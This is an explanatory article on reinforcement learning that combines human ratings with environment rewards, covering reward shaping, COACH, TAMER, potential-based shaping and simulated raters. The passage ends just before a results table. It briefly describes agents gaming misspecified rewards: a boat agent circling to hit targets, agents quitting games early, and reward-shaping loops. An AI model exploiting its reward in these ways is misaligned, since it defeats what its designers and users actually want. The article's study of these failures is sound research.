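# Interactive reinforcement learning from human ratings: combining people's scores with environment rewards

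## What it means to train an agent on people's ratings

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number that measures how well it did, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher numbers. Usually a programmer writes the rule that produces the number. In interactive reinforcement learning, as Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) describe it in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, a user watches what the agent does, evaluates it, and gives feedback that alters some part of the learning algorithm. A user who gives feedback as a score is a rater. Most raters have no training in machine learning, and they do not write code or demonstrate the task.

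Often the agent also receives a programmed reward, called the environment reward, and the designer has to combine the two signals. This differs from most reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method companies use to train chatbots. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) covers methods in which human feedback is the only source of information about the goal. It excludes methods that combine ratings with an environment reward, because there the feedback supplements a goal that has already been specified.

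### A corridor with a goal

A simple example is a corridor of five squares, where the agent starts in square 1 and the goal is square 5. On each turn the agent steps left or right, and a step left from square 1 hits the wall and leaves it in place. The agent loses 1 point for every step and gains 10 for reaching the goal, so the step into square 5 gives it a net 9 points. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) used the same two numbers for a maze in which an agent looks for a treasure.

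The agent's square is its state, a step left or right is an action, and the points are the environment reward. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, usually a set of probabilities. Suppose this agent always steps right from squares 2, 3 and 4, but in square 1 it is equally likely to step left or right, so it bumps into the wall half the time.

Reinforcement learning aims at the return, which is the sum of all the rewards to come, with later ones counting for less. A discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, does the shrinking:

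return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight from square 1 to the goal earns −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + (0.729 × 9) = 3.85. If it bumps into the wall once first, it earns −1 + (0.9 × 3.85) = 2.47.

The Q-value of an action is the expected return from taking that action in a given state and following the policy afterwards. In square 1, stepping right has a Q-value of 3.85. Stepping left has a Q-value of 1.33, because it causes a bump and the next coin flip may well lead to another. The policy takes each action half the time, so the average Q-value in square 1 is 2.59, which is the value of the state. An action's advantage is its Q-value minus the state's value, so stepping right has an advantage of +1.26 and stepping left has an advantage of −1.26.

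Advantage depends on what the agent currently does. If the agent stopped choosing its direction by coin flip and always stepped right, the advantage of stepping right would fall to zero, even though the corridor had not changed. Researchers differ on whether a person's praise behaves more like a Q-value or an advantage, and have built different algorithms accordingly.

### One round of rating

The coin-tossing agent counts as pretrained because it has a working policy before anyone rates it. It could have learned that policy from environment reward or from demonstrations. Kaufmann and colleagues mention using feedback to refine abilities that an agent picked up in earlier training. This agent has room for refinement because it reaches the goal but wastes steps at the wall.

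The round begins when the agent acts and the software records a clip. In this clip, the agent bumps into the wall once and then takes four steps to the right. A rater watches the five steps, finds them a little clumsy, and gives them 4 out of 10.

The learning algorithm should not take the 4 as it stands. As a raw reward, any score above 0 would count as a gain, including the score of a clip that the rater disliked. So the designer converts it. One simple conversion subtracts 5 and divides by 5, which maps 0 to −1, 5 to 0 and 10 to +1. The 4 becomes −0.2, and this is the human reward. (The conversion assumes that raters use 5 to mean "neither good nor bad", and they may not.)

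Next, the algorithm has to assign the human reward to particular actions. The crudest way is to add −0.2 to the environment reward for each of the five steps, which brings the bump's total reward to −1.2. This is a form of reward shaping, and ratings can also enter the learning rule in other places.

Last comes the update. In one common family of algorithms, actor-critic methods, the program compares what happened with what it expected. Najar and Chetouani (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, give the formula for the error:

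δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

V is the value of a state, which is 2.59 for square 1. A bump leaves the agent in square 1, so δ = −1.2 + (0.9 × 2.59) − 2.59 = −1.46. A negative error lowers the probability of that action in that state, and a positive one raises it. Without the rating, the error would have been −1.26, so the rating slightly strengthened a change that the environment reward already favoured. The agent now bumps into the wall less often, the software records a new clip, and the cycle repeats.

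This method can penalize correct actions. In the corridor, the four steps right were correct, but each received the same −0.2 as the bump. Averaging over many clips corrects this, because steps right also appear in clips without a bump, which might score 9 (a human reward of +0.8). Their average reward therefore rises above the bump's. Researchers use the term "credit assignment problem" for the difficulty of working out which actions earned a rating. Solving it by averaging takes many ratings.

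When people rate an agent live, it has moved on by the time they react. Zhang and colleagues shifted all feedback back by a fixed delay, 1 second in their two maze games and 2 seconds in a bowling game. They chose these delays by testing on themselves. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe a system that pauses the agent after every step and others that treat the delay as a probability distribution. They also report an experiment in which a small change in the assumed timing greatly affected performance.

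### What raters can be asked for

The simplest feedback is binary, with one button for good and another for bad. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi attribute the method's popularity to how easy it is for non-experts to use. Some systems add a neutral option. But binary ratings don't show degree, so in the corridor the agent gets the same "bad" for one bump as for ten.

With a scalar rating, a score from an ordered range such as 0 to 10, a rater can tell those two clips apart. Zhang and colleagues use this point to argue against the three-button design, which they say discards any judgment between its three options and distracts raters with clicking. Their raters hovered a mouse over a window to give a continuous score at every step. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) gives the range as −1 to 1.

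A finer scale carries more information only if people use it consistently, and they may not. Kaufmann and colleagues note that a score for a single clip has no built-in point of comparison, so raters have to remember what a 4 meant twenty clips ago to stay consistent. Interfaces can help. *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) showed users four earlier clips with their scores next to each new one, and let them revise the old scores or skip a clip they found hard to judge. About 300 scores were enough to train a good policy for a simulated button-pressing task, though only a handful of people took part. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) let participants replay each clip as often as they needed before categorizing it.

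Pairwise comparison avoids the memory problem by showing two clips and asking which is better. The usual way to learn from the answers is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the rater prefers clip 1 with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

where R₁ and R₂ are the returns of the two clips. For the direct walk (3.85) against the walk with one bump (2.47), that gives an 80% chance that the rater picks the direct walk. The algorithm works backwards, looking for the rewards that make the observed choices most likely.

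Kaufmann and colleagues consider comparisons easier to give than ratings and less open to bias and inconsistency. But they note that each comparison conveys little information and that the two clips have to be roughly comparable. A clip that starts in square 4 will look better than one that starts in square 1 almost regardless of what the agent does, whereas a person who rates each clip separately can allow for the starting point. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023) bases its method on evaluations of individual clips, with no comparison between them.

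### Using ratings directly, or fitting a model to them

In the round above, the algorithm used the rating once, on the clip that the rater had watched. Najar and Chetouani call this model-free. In the model-based alternative, the algorithm fits a function to past ratings to predict the score a person would give. The agent can then use this human-reward model to keep training on behaviour that nobody has watched. For example, if raters mark down bumps in the corridor, the model predicts a low score for the next bump even when no rater is present.

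In GUIDE, a person's scores go directly into the agent's reward for ten minutes, while a neural network learns to predict them by reducing the difference between predicted and actual scores. The person then leaves, and the network supplies the scores for another ten minutes. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) fits its model differently, treating each rating as both a category and a number and learning how much weight to give each.

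Kaufmann and colleagues list two practical benefits of a separate model. Engineers can test it on its own before any agent learns from it, and the agent can practise on far more episodes than people could label. But a model fitted to ratings also learns their systematic errors and applies them at every step of training. Fitting the model also requires an assumption about how people rate. Zhang and colleagues assume that feedback follows a fixed mapping from the state and action to a score, although they note in the same paper that people's criteria often change during training. If a rater forgives bumps early on and punishes them later, the network is trained on conflicting scores for the same behaviour.

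### Why designers keep both signals

Once someone has written the rule for the environment reward, it returns a number after every step without further human effort, and the same event always earns the same number. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that a person cannot take over this job because it demands too much effort, the agent would have to wait for each answer, and people find it hard to give numerical rewards consistently.

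A reward that is easy to compute may give the agent little guidance. In the corridor, every step earns −1, whether left or right, so the reward doesn't indicate which direction leads to the goal until the agent has reached it once. An agent that chooses by coin toss in every square needs 20 steps on average to reach a goal four moves away, and 2,550 to reach one fifty moves away. Researchers call such a reward sparse. A rater who can see the goal could mark steps towards it as good from the start.

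An environment reward can also fail to match what people want. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi retell the case of an agent that drove a boat in a race. The reward function rewarded hitting targets along the track, and the agent learned to collect targets instead of heading for the finish. Kaufmann and colleagues describe agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. The corridor would produce the same behaviour if the goal were twelve steps from the start and an exit were one step away. Without discounting, the full walk would then earn −2, while leaving at once would earn −1.

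People who know a task but could not have written its reward rule can still rate an agent, and their ratings can supply what the programmer left out. In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, one of Knox and Stone's main reasons for combining ratings with environment reward (which they call "MDP reward") is that agents need fewer trials if users without programming skills can pass on what they know.

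The environment reward is still needed alongside ratings, partly because people give less feedback as a session goes on. Akalin and Loutfi (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, attribute this decline to boredom and fatigue. They also report that people give more reward than punishment, which can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. Suppose a generous rater gives every clip in the corridor a 7, which is a human reward of +0.4 per step. With no environment reward and no time limit, an agent that never reaches the goal collects a discounted total of 4, while one that walks straight there collects only 1.38. The ratings alone would therefore teach the agent to avoid the goal. With the environment reward added back, the totals are −6 for never reaching the goal and 5.23 for walking straight there.

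Combining the two signals works in this example because the environment reward is correct and larger than the ratings. In the boat example, the environment reward is faulty, so if hitting targets adds more reward than the raters' disapproval subtracts, the agent will keep collecting targets. How much the combination helps therefore depends on which signal is wrong, how wrong it is, and how heavily each is weighted.

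Evidence about training agents on people's ratings comes from theory, simulations, experiments with people, and deployed products. Theory can establish what a learning rule will converge to if raters behave as the proof assumes. Simulations replace the person with a program that makes known errors, so researchers can vary one error at a time over thousands of runs, but the program makes only the errors that someone thought to include. Experiments with people reveal the errors that raters actually make, but most of these experiments are small. Zhang and colleagues, who recruited 50 participants, complain that earlier studies typically had fewer than ten, often including the designers themselves. Deployed products show whether ordinary users will give ratings and whether a system can learn from them at scale, but a product usually changes in several ways at once, so it is hard to attribute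 any particular improvement to the ratings.

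## Theory: where a human rating can enter the learning rule

In the round of rating described above, the algorithm added the human reward to the environment reward. A designer could instead use the human reward to adjust an action's Q-value, to influence the choice of action without changing any stored value, or in place of the advantage. Each option assumes something different about what a rater means by a score. If that assumption is wrong, an agent can learn the wrong behaviour from sensible ratings.

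The formulas below follow Najar and Chetouani, with small changes in notation. R is the environment reward, Rₕ is the human reward, and β is a weight that the designer chooses. In the last row, θ is the set of adjustable numbers that determine the policy, α is the learning rate, and ∇ln π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that makes action a more likely in state s.

| Where the rating enters | Formula | What a rating has to mean |
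|---|---|---|
| Reward | R′ = R + βRₕ | A payoff for this step alone, which the algorithm sums with later payoffs |
| Q-value | Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + βRₕ(s, a) | A verdict on the action that already allows for its later effects |
| Action choice | Take the action with the highest Q(s, a) + βRₕ(s, a) | The same kind of verdict, but used only as advice |
| Advantage | θ ← θ + αRₕ∇ln π(s, a) | A comparison with what the agent usually does in that state |

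Najar and Chetouani classify both action choice and advantage as policy shaping, because both change the policy and leave the reward alone. Policy shaping also includes a Bayesian method that treats feedback as evidence about which action is correct. Action choice needs a human-reward model to predict ratings, because the agent has to compare actions it has not taken yet. In a variant called control sharing, with probability β the agent takes the action with the highest predicted rating, and otherwise it follows its own policy.

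### The same ratings in different places

The corridor example shows how much the placement matters. Suppose there is no discounting and the agent has learned the correct Q-values from the environment reward. From square 2, walking straight to the goal earns −1 − 1 + 9 = 7, while stepping left first and then walking to the goal earns 5. A rater gives +3 for each step towards the goal and 0 for each step away, and β is 1.

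If the ratings affect only the choice of action, the agent compares 7 + 3 = 10 for stepping right with 5 + 0 = 5 for stepping left, and goes right. If a confused rater gave the +3 to steps left instead, the comparison would be 7 against 8, and the agent would wrongly go left. But its stored Q-values would still be 7 and 5, so once β fell below two-thirds, the agent would go right without relearning anything.

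Writing the ratings into the Q-values produces the same choice in square 2 but distorts the estimate for square 1. The algorithm also uses Q-values to estimate future rewards, so with a stored value of 10 in square 2, its next estimate for stepping right from square 1 is −1 + 10 = 9, when the correct figure is 6. It then needs further experience to correct the error. Najar and Chetouani attribute such problems to a mismatch between Q-values and ratings. A Q-value depends on how far away the goal is, because discounting shrinks distant rewards, whereas a rating reflects only the person's preference about the latest action.

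Adding the ratings to the reward makes the algorithm sum them over the whole walk. But a rater who scores a move highly because it leads to the goal has already considered what comes later, so the sum counts the same future benefit several times.

### How added ratings can pay for a loop

With the ratings added to the reward, the straight walk from square 1 earns 6 from the environment and 12 from the rater, for a total of 18. If the agent steps right and then left again, it loses 2 points from the environment and gains 3 from the rater, for a net gain of 1. An agent that makes n such loops before walking to the goal therefore earns 18 + n. Since each extra loop raises the total, the agent gets more reward by never finishing.

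The rater behaved reasonably, praising progress and staying silent about setbacks. If they had also given −3 for steps away, each loop would have earned −2 + 3 − 3 = −2. The total after n loops would have been 18 − 2n, so the best number of loops would have been zero.

Milder remedies also work in this corridor. Any rating below −1 for a step away makes the loop lose points overall, and so does a β below two-thirds, because the praise then adds less than the two steps subtract. But both remedies depend on the environment subtracting 1 point per step. Many tasks have no such penalty and give no reward until the agent succeeds. In those tasks, without discounting, any net praise for going round in a circle increases the agent's total reward.

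Reward loops appeared in practice before anyone studied them with human raters. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a programmed bonus for progress taught a simulated cyclist to ride in circles. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier findings that algorithms which treat human feedback as reward often have the same problem.

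### Potential-based shaping

There is a form of added reward that can never make a loop worthwhile. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding F leaves the set of best policies unchanged. Their proof relies on potentials cancelling along a route. In the corridor, if the potential is −3 times the distance to the goal, squares 1 to 5 have potentials of −12, −9, −6, −3 and 0. Without discounting, each step right earns +3, each step left earns −3, and a bump against the wall earns 0. A rater who gives +3 for steps right and −3 for steps left is therefore applying the formula without knowing it. Each time a route from square 1 to the goal passes through an intermediate square, that square's potential is added once and subtracted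 once, which leaves only Φ(5) − Φ(1) = 12. Every route to the goal collects the same 12 points, so the extra reward cannot change which route is best.

With discounting, no rater would work out the correct scores. At γ = 0.9, the four steps right should earn 3.9, 3.6, 3.3 and 3.0, and a bump in square 1 should earn (0.9 × −12) + 12 = +1.2. No rater would think of praising a bump, but the 1.2 points make up for the one-step delay it causes, which shrinks the remaining 12 points to 10.8. The total is 12 with or without the bump.

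Ng and colleagues also proved that a designer who knows nothing about how an environment behaves can be sure of preserving its best policies only with an added reward of this form (apart from rescaling the original reward). Other forms can leave the best policies unchanged in particular cases, such as a rating of −2 for steps away in the corridor. Arbitrary human ratings may therefore change the best policy, but do not always do so.

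Bahrpeyma explains that, in tasks that end, the guarantee also requires the potential to have the same final value whatever the agent did to get there, usually zero. In the earlier corridor with an exit, leaving at once earned −1 and the twelve-step walk to the goal earned −2. With +3 for each step towards the goal and −3 for the step to the exit, the walk earns 34 and leaving earns −4, so the walk becomes the better choice. To preserve the original order, the potential has to be zero at both the exit and the goal, which means the step to the exit would have to earn +36 instead of −3.

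The raters might want this reversal. Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy under the environment reward even when that reward is faulty. In the boat race, ratings converted to this form could change how quickly the agent learned, but collecting targets would remain the best policy. A designer who wants ratings to correct the environment reward has to give up that guarantee.

Raters also change their standards over time. Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem in 2012 to potentials that change during learning. The agent has to subtract the old potential when it leaves a state and add the new one when it arrives:

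F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

The same pairing applies to a weight β that shrinks over time. Bahrpeyma points out that each potential inside the formula has to be multiplied by the value of β at its own time step, because multiplying F as a whole by β does not preserve the guarantee. Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, use a weaker safeguard. They shrink the weight on the ratings after the person stops giving feedback, so that the environment reward alone eventually determines the best policy. Until then the agent has no such guarantee, and what it learned from the ratings can remain in its Q-values afterward.

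In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed an algorithm that comes close to turning any set of ratings into a potential automatically. It learns a value function from arbitrary advice and uses that function as the potential. They claimed that the best policy would stay the same, but Bahrpeyma reports that Behboudian and colleagues later refuted this, both in theory and by experiment. In their tests, the correction needed to restore the guarantee removed much of the method's benefit. Behboudian and colleagues instead used the advice when choosing actions and reduced its influence to zero over time. Under their stated conditions, the agent reaches an optimal policy even if the advice is misleading.

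Even a valid potential may not speed up learning. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for agents that store a separate Q-value for each state and action, potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting the Q-values at Φ instead of zero. A bad potential therefore gives the agent bad initial estimates, which can slow its learning. Bahrpeyma also cites work by Gupta and colleagues identifying settings where potential-based shaping substantially impairs performance.

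### Mostly positive ratings and the discount factor

Ratings would behave like a potential only if people punished a step back as firmly as they praised the step forward. But people give more reward than punishment, as Akalin and Loutfi reported. Adding such feedback to the reward creates loops that Najar and Chetouani call "positive circuits", and they cite Knox and Stone's work on discounting as one demonstration.

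The discount factor determines how much an agent gains from a loop. Take an agent in square 4 that learns from ratings alone, with +3 for steps towards the goal and 0 for steps away. If it steps right, it earns 3 and the episode ends. If it steps left, returns to square 4 and then finishes, it earns 0 + 3γ + 3γ². The detour earns more when γ + γ² is greater than 1, or when γ is above about 0.62. A rater who gives +1 for steps away lowers this threshold to about 0.46. Most reinforcement learning uses discount factors well above both figures.

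At γ = 0 this incentive disappears. The agent compares 3 with 0, or 3 with 1, and steps right in both cases. The rater can be as generous as they like, as long as the better action gets the higher score. Najar and Chetouani report that Knox and Stone compared several discount factors for human reward and found that zero worked best. Dorigo and Colombetti had already used a discount factor of zero in 1994 to train agents on immediate feedback about each action.

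Knox and colleagues explain that it can be reasonable to look only at the immediate rating, because a person watching an agent already has an idea of where its behaviour will lead. Their approval or disapproval therefore covers the long term. Knox and Stone built this assumption into TAMER, which learns to predict a person's ratings and takes the action with the highest predicted rating, without adding up future ratings.

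The same idea links two of the places in the table. For a fixed policy, the expected return from the summed reward splits into two parts:

Q = Q_R + Q_H

Q_R is the expected total of the environment reward, and Q_H is the expected total of the human reward (leaving out the weight β). Knox and colleagues point out that the two can have different discount factors. If they have the same one, the result is ordinary addition of the human reward to the environment reward. If the human reward's discount factor is zero, Q_H includes only the rating of the current action. The agent then chooses the action with the highest Q_R + Rₕ, which is the action-choice formula. Intermediate discount factors give a range of methods between the two.

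Their experiment with a simulated car favoured the zero end of this range. Adding predicted ratings to the reward helped while people were training the agent, but performance collapsed within 50 episodes after they stopped. Using the ratings only to choose actions improved performance overall. Knox and colleagues attribute the collapse to bootstrapping (updating the estimate for one state from the estimate for the next), which had spread the predicted ratings through the Q-values. The evidence is indirect because they inferred the cause from the timing of the collapse.

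If the agent considers only the immediate rating, the rater has to think ahead for it. When an obstacle blocks the direct path, the agent has to move away from the goal to get around it. A rater who marks down every step away will keep the agent stuck, and the agent doesn't count later rewards that could correct the mistake. A discount factor of zero also can't prevent every loop. If the highest-rated action in one state leads to a second state, and the highest-rated action there leads back, the agent will go back and forth. Some of the agents that Knox and colleagues tested on ratings alone circled forever from certain starting points. Adding an environment reward to the ratings gives the agent a way out, because wasting time lowers Q_R.

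### Feedback that depends on what the agent already does

TAMER assumes that a given action in a given state deserves the same rating whenever it occurs. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square on a grid as fast as possible without crossing any green squares. The researchers told them that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good", and showed them examples. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs took a needlessly long detour around them, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route.

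After every step, participants set a slider between −50 and +50. Its labels ranged from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats, with "do nothing" at zero. The researchers scripted all the dogs' behaviour. In the first two episodes, each participant saw a dog that was consistently bad, alright or good. In the third, every dog took the alright route, so the researchers could compare how the three groups rated an identical first step.

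Participants praised or punished the same step depending on what the dog had done before. Those who had watched a bad dog gave the step a median rating of +24 (mean 9.8), those who had watched an alright dog gave it −23.5 (mean −18.3), and those who had watched a good dog gave it −18 (mean −10.8). The bad-dog group differed significantly from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other.

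This is good evidence against fixed ratings, but the cause is less certain. The researchers had told participants how good the dog was, which may have encouraged grading on improvement. Participants may also have reacted to the contrast with the last thing they saw, without forming any view of the dog's policy.

MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that feedback resembles an advantage, but the numbers fit this only roughly. If a dog always takes the detour, the first step of the detour has an advantage of zero, so participants in that group should have left the slider near "do nothing". Instead, they punished the step. They may have been judging the dog partly against what it ought to do by then.

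The advantage reproduces three habits that MacGlashan and colleagues consider useful in a trainer. The first is giving stronger feedback for bigger changes in quality, which follows from the definition of advantage. The second is praising less as the agent learns a good behavior. In the corridor, the advantage of stepping right vanishes once the agent always does it. The third is rewarding a mediocre action while it is an improvement and punishing it later. If three actions have Q-values of 1, 2 and 3, the middle action's advantage is about +1 when the agent almost always takes the worst action, and falls to about −1 once it almost always takes the best.

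### COACH: using the rating as the advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues built the algorithm COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on this idea. In an ordinary actor-critic method, the error δ equals, on average, the advantage of the action just taken if the agent's estimates of state values are accurate. If a person's feedback is also an advantage, it can replace δ, and the agent no longer needs to estimate state values.

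The derivation starts from a standard result on policy gradients. To raise the expected return, the algorithm should change the policy's parameters in the direction

Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(s, a) Q(s, a)

where d(s) reflects how often the agent visits state s, with later visits counting for less. The agent can't try every action in every state before each update, so it uses the one it has just taken. Frequent actions would then count too heavily, and dividing by the action's probability corrects for this. With f as the person's feedback, the update is

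Δθ = α∇π(s, a) f / π(s, a)

Since ∇π/π equals ∇ln π, this is the same as the advantage formula in the table.

It makes no difference on average whether f is a Q-value or an advantage. The probabilities of all the actions in a state sum to 1, so any change that raises some of them lowers others by the same amount, and the gradients sum to zero. An amount that is the same for every action in a state therefore cancels out. The condition for COACH to work is that, on average,

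f = Q(s, a) − v(s)

where v(s) can be any number that depends only on the state. Raters can be harsh or generous, and can be harsher in some states than in others. What they have to get right is the difference between the actions available in the same state.

This makes COACH much less vulnerable to positive ratings than a method that adds them to the reward. The generous rater in the previous section gave every clip a 7, which taught the agent to avoid the goal. Under COACH, the same constant praise would on average leave the policy unchanged. In the short run, though, each positive score strengthens whatever action the agent has just taken, so constant praise adds noise and could push a fast-learning agent into an arbitrary habit.

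For the coin-tossing agent in square 1, stepping right had an advantage of 1.26. Suppose the policy has one preference number per action and converts the preferences into probabilities with the usual exponential formula. With a learning rate of 0.5, if the agent steps right and the rater gives 1.26, the update raises the preference for right by 0.315 and lowers the preference for left by the same amount. The probability of stepping right rises from 50% to 65%. The advantage of stepping right falls to 0.70, so an ideal rater would give about half as much praise next time.

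MacGlashan and colleagues claim that COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy whose return no small change would improve. The return here is the discounted total of whatever reward the rater has in mind. The claim assumes that feedback satisfies the condition above for the agent's current policy, and that the updates reflect how often that policy visits each state. A rater would have to look inside the agent to know its policy exactly, and MacGlashan and colleagues accept that in practice people estimate it from what they see. Nobody has shown that real raters' scores are proportional to differences in Q-value. The dog experiment tested how feedback changes with the dog's history, not whether it is proportional in this way.

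### The robot test

For live use, MacGlashan and colleagues added a fixed delay correction like the one in GUIDE. The algorithm also keeps eligibility traces, running records of recent actions whose influence fades with time, so one score can affect a stretch of behaviour.

They tested this version on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds the robot chose between moving forward, moving backward, turning either way and doing nothing. The trainer used a Nintendo Wii controller to give +1, −1 or +4, and the algorithm shifted all feedback six steps earlier, or about 0.2 seconds. It applied +1 and −1 through a trace that lost half its strength in under half a second, and +4 through one that took nearly four minutes to do so, which let the trainer use +4 to reward a long sequence of actions.

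The robot learned five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. The three simple ones were following a ball, keeping a set distance from it, and hiding from it. The other two combined several skills. To make the robot go back and forth between the ball and a cylinder, the trainer taught it to approach and turn away from each object separately. To teach it to drive to the cylinder, the trainer first taught it to follow the ball, then used the ball to lure it there and gave it a final rating of +4. Afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball.

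TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but failed at the two combined ones, and it tended to forget old behaviours when it learned new ones. MacGlashan and colleagues constructed a case that shows why. They used a burst of rapid rewards, which added up to a large score, to teach the robot to stay still near the ball. They then taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. TAMER had predicted a high score for staying still, so the single small reward lowered that prediction below the one for moving. In COACH, a positive score can only strengthen the action it refers to.

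The test shows that COACH can learn quickly on a physical robot with noisy camera images. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary raters, because the only trainer was one of the paper's co-authors, who deliberately varied the strength of feedback and tapered it off. COACH was designed to exploit these habits and TAMER handles them badly, so the comparison favoured COACH. The convergence claim also doesn't strictly apply to the robot, because its camera did not show the full state of the room and the researchers used a variant of the update that changed action preferences directly.

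The test also had no environment reward. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that adding one would be straightforward, and the formulas support this. An actor-critic agent could update its policy with δ + βf, where δ is its estimate of the advantage under the environment reward. If f is an advantage under the reward the rater has in mind, the sum is an advantage under the environment reward plus β times the rater's. When the rater and the programmer want the same thing, the best policy stays the same and the agent has more information to help find it. But if they disagree, the agent learns a compromise that depends on β, and it returns to the best policy for the environment reward only if β fades to zero.

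## Simulations: how much rating error learning tolerates

COACH and the other learning rules each assume that raters behave in a particular way. Researchers use simulations to test how much it matters when raters behave differently. They replace the human rater with a program, add a known amount of error to its ratings, and measure how much worse the agent learns.

### Building a simulated rater

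A simulated rater needs a source of correct answers and a way to add errors to them. The answers can come from a hand-written rule, from records of how real users behaved, or from an agent that has already learned the task. In *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) list the human faults a researcher might add and suggest how to program most of them.

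| Fault | How the program imitates it |
|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | Gives the wrong answer with a set probability |
| Limited availability | Stays silent with a set probability |
| Delay | Holds back some answers, so that they arrive after the agent has moved on |
| Reward bias | Leans towards praise or towards punishment |
| Partial knowledge | Answers only in some parts of the task |
| Cognitive bias | Takes its answers from a half-trained agent that has its own preferred route |
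| Drift | Changes what it counts as success during training |

To simulate errors in scalar ratings, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) shifts each rating on a 1-to-10 scale by a random amount drawn from a bell curve, cut off at the ends of the scale. B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark, simulates raters with various faults who compare two clips. One fault is short-sightedness, where the rater gives the end of a clip more weight than the beginning. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts B-Pref's faults to good-or-bad labels on single clips. In the harsher of its two settings, the mistake rate is 20% and the skip rate is 25%.

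Bignold and colleagues tested accuracy and availability in Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough speed to climb one of them. The environment reward is −1 per step until the car reaches the top. The simulated rater approves when the car accelerates in the direction it is already moving. The algorithm adds 1 to the environment reward for approval and subtracts 1 for disapproval. The researchers set accuracy and availability each to 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%, which made 36 raters, and ran 100 experiments with each rater.

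When the advice was accurate, even a little of it greatly sped up learning, and further advice added less and less. Performance got worse quickly as accuracy fell, and the largest drop came at 40%, because the ratings then favor wrong actions on average. At 60% accuracy, a correct action receives +0.2 on average and a wrong one −0.2. At 40%, the signs swap, so with the environment reward included, a correct action earns −1.2 and a wrong one −0.8. With the agent's discount factor of 0.9, an endless series of wrong actions is worth −8. A climb of more than about ten steps is worth less than that, so from most positions the agent does better by never finishing the climb. Bignold and colleagues note that the agent cannot recover while the bad advice continues, because it cannot tell the rater's points from the environment's.

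### Policy shaping: putting the rater's accuracy into the formula

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) gives the agent an explicit estimate of how reliable its rater is. Its algorithm, Advise, is the Bayesian method mentioned in the theory section. After each action the rater may say "right" or "wrong", and Advise treats that label as evidence about whether the action is the best one in that state, rather than converting it into reward.

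Two numbers describe the rater. L is the chance that the rater answers at all, and C is the chance that an answer is correct. For each action in each state, the algorithm keeps a count Δ, the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. Suppose that, before any labels arrive, the action is as likely to be good as bad. A good action draws the label "right" with probability C, and a bad action draws it with probability 1 − C. Each "right" therefore multiplies the odds that the action is good by C/(1 − C), and each "wrong" divides them by the same amount. Written as a probability, the result is

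P(good) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

For a rater with C = 0.8, one "right" makes the odds 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. Two make them 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. Five "rights" and three "wrongs" also give 0.94, because only the difference between the two counts matters. If C is 0.5, the formula gives 0.5 whatever the labels, so the agent ignores a rater who guesses.

Griffith and colleagues also assumed that each state has only one best action, so praise for one action counts against the others. The feedback policy π_F gives action a a probability proportional to

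C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

The agent has a second policy, π_R, which it learns from environment reward. Here the researchers used Bayesian Q-learning, which stores a bell curve for each Q-value instead of a single number. By drawing a value from every curve many times and counting how often each action comes out on top, the algorithm estimates the chance that each action is best. It then multiplies the two policies and rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to 1:

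π ∝ π_R × π_F

An inexperienced agent is in square 1 of the corridor, and its few rewards so far suggest only a 40% chance that right is the better step. A rater with C = 0.8 has twice labelled the step right as correct and has not commented on the step left. The feedback scores are 0.8² = 0.64 for right and 0.2² = 0.04 for left, which rescale to 0.94 and 0.06. Multiplying these by 0.4 and 0.6 and rescaling again gives a 91% chance of stepping right. If long experience had instead suggested a 1% chance that right is better, the same two labels would have raised it only to 14%. The designer does not have to choose a weight β, because the strength of the evidence on each side determines how much the labels and the rewards count.

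The tests used small versions of two video games. Pac-Man had a 5 × 5 grid with two food pellets and one ghost, and Frogger had a 4 × 4 grid with two cars and two water hazards. A person labelled the best action in every state beforehand, and the simulated rater answered from those labels with chosen values of L and C. The table gives the reward collected over 300 episodes, averaged over 500 runs and scaled so that 0 is the result for an agent with no rater and 1 is the highest possible. Each cell lists Pac-Man first, then Frogger.

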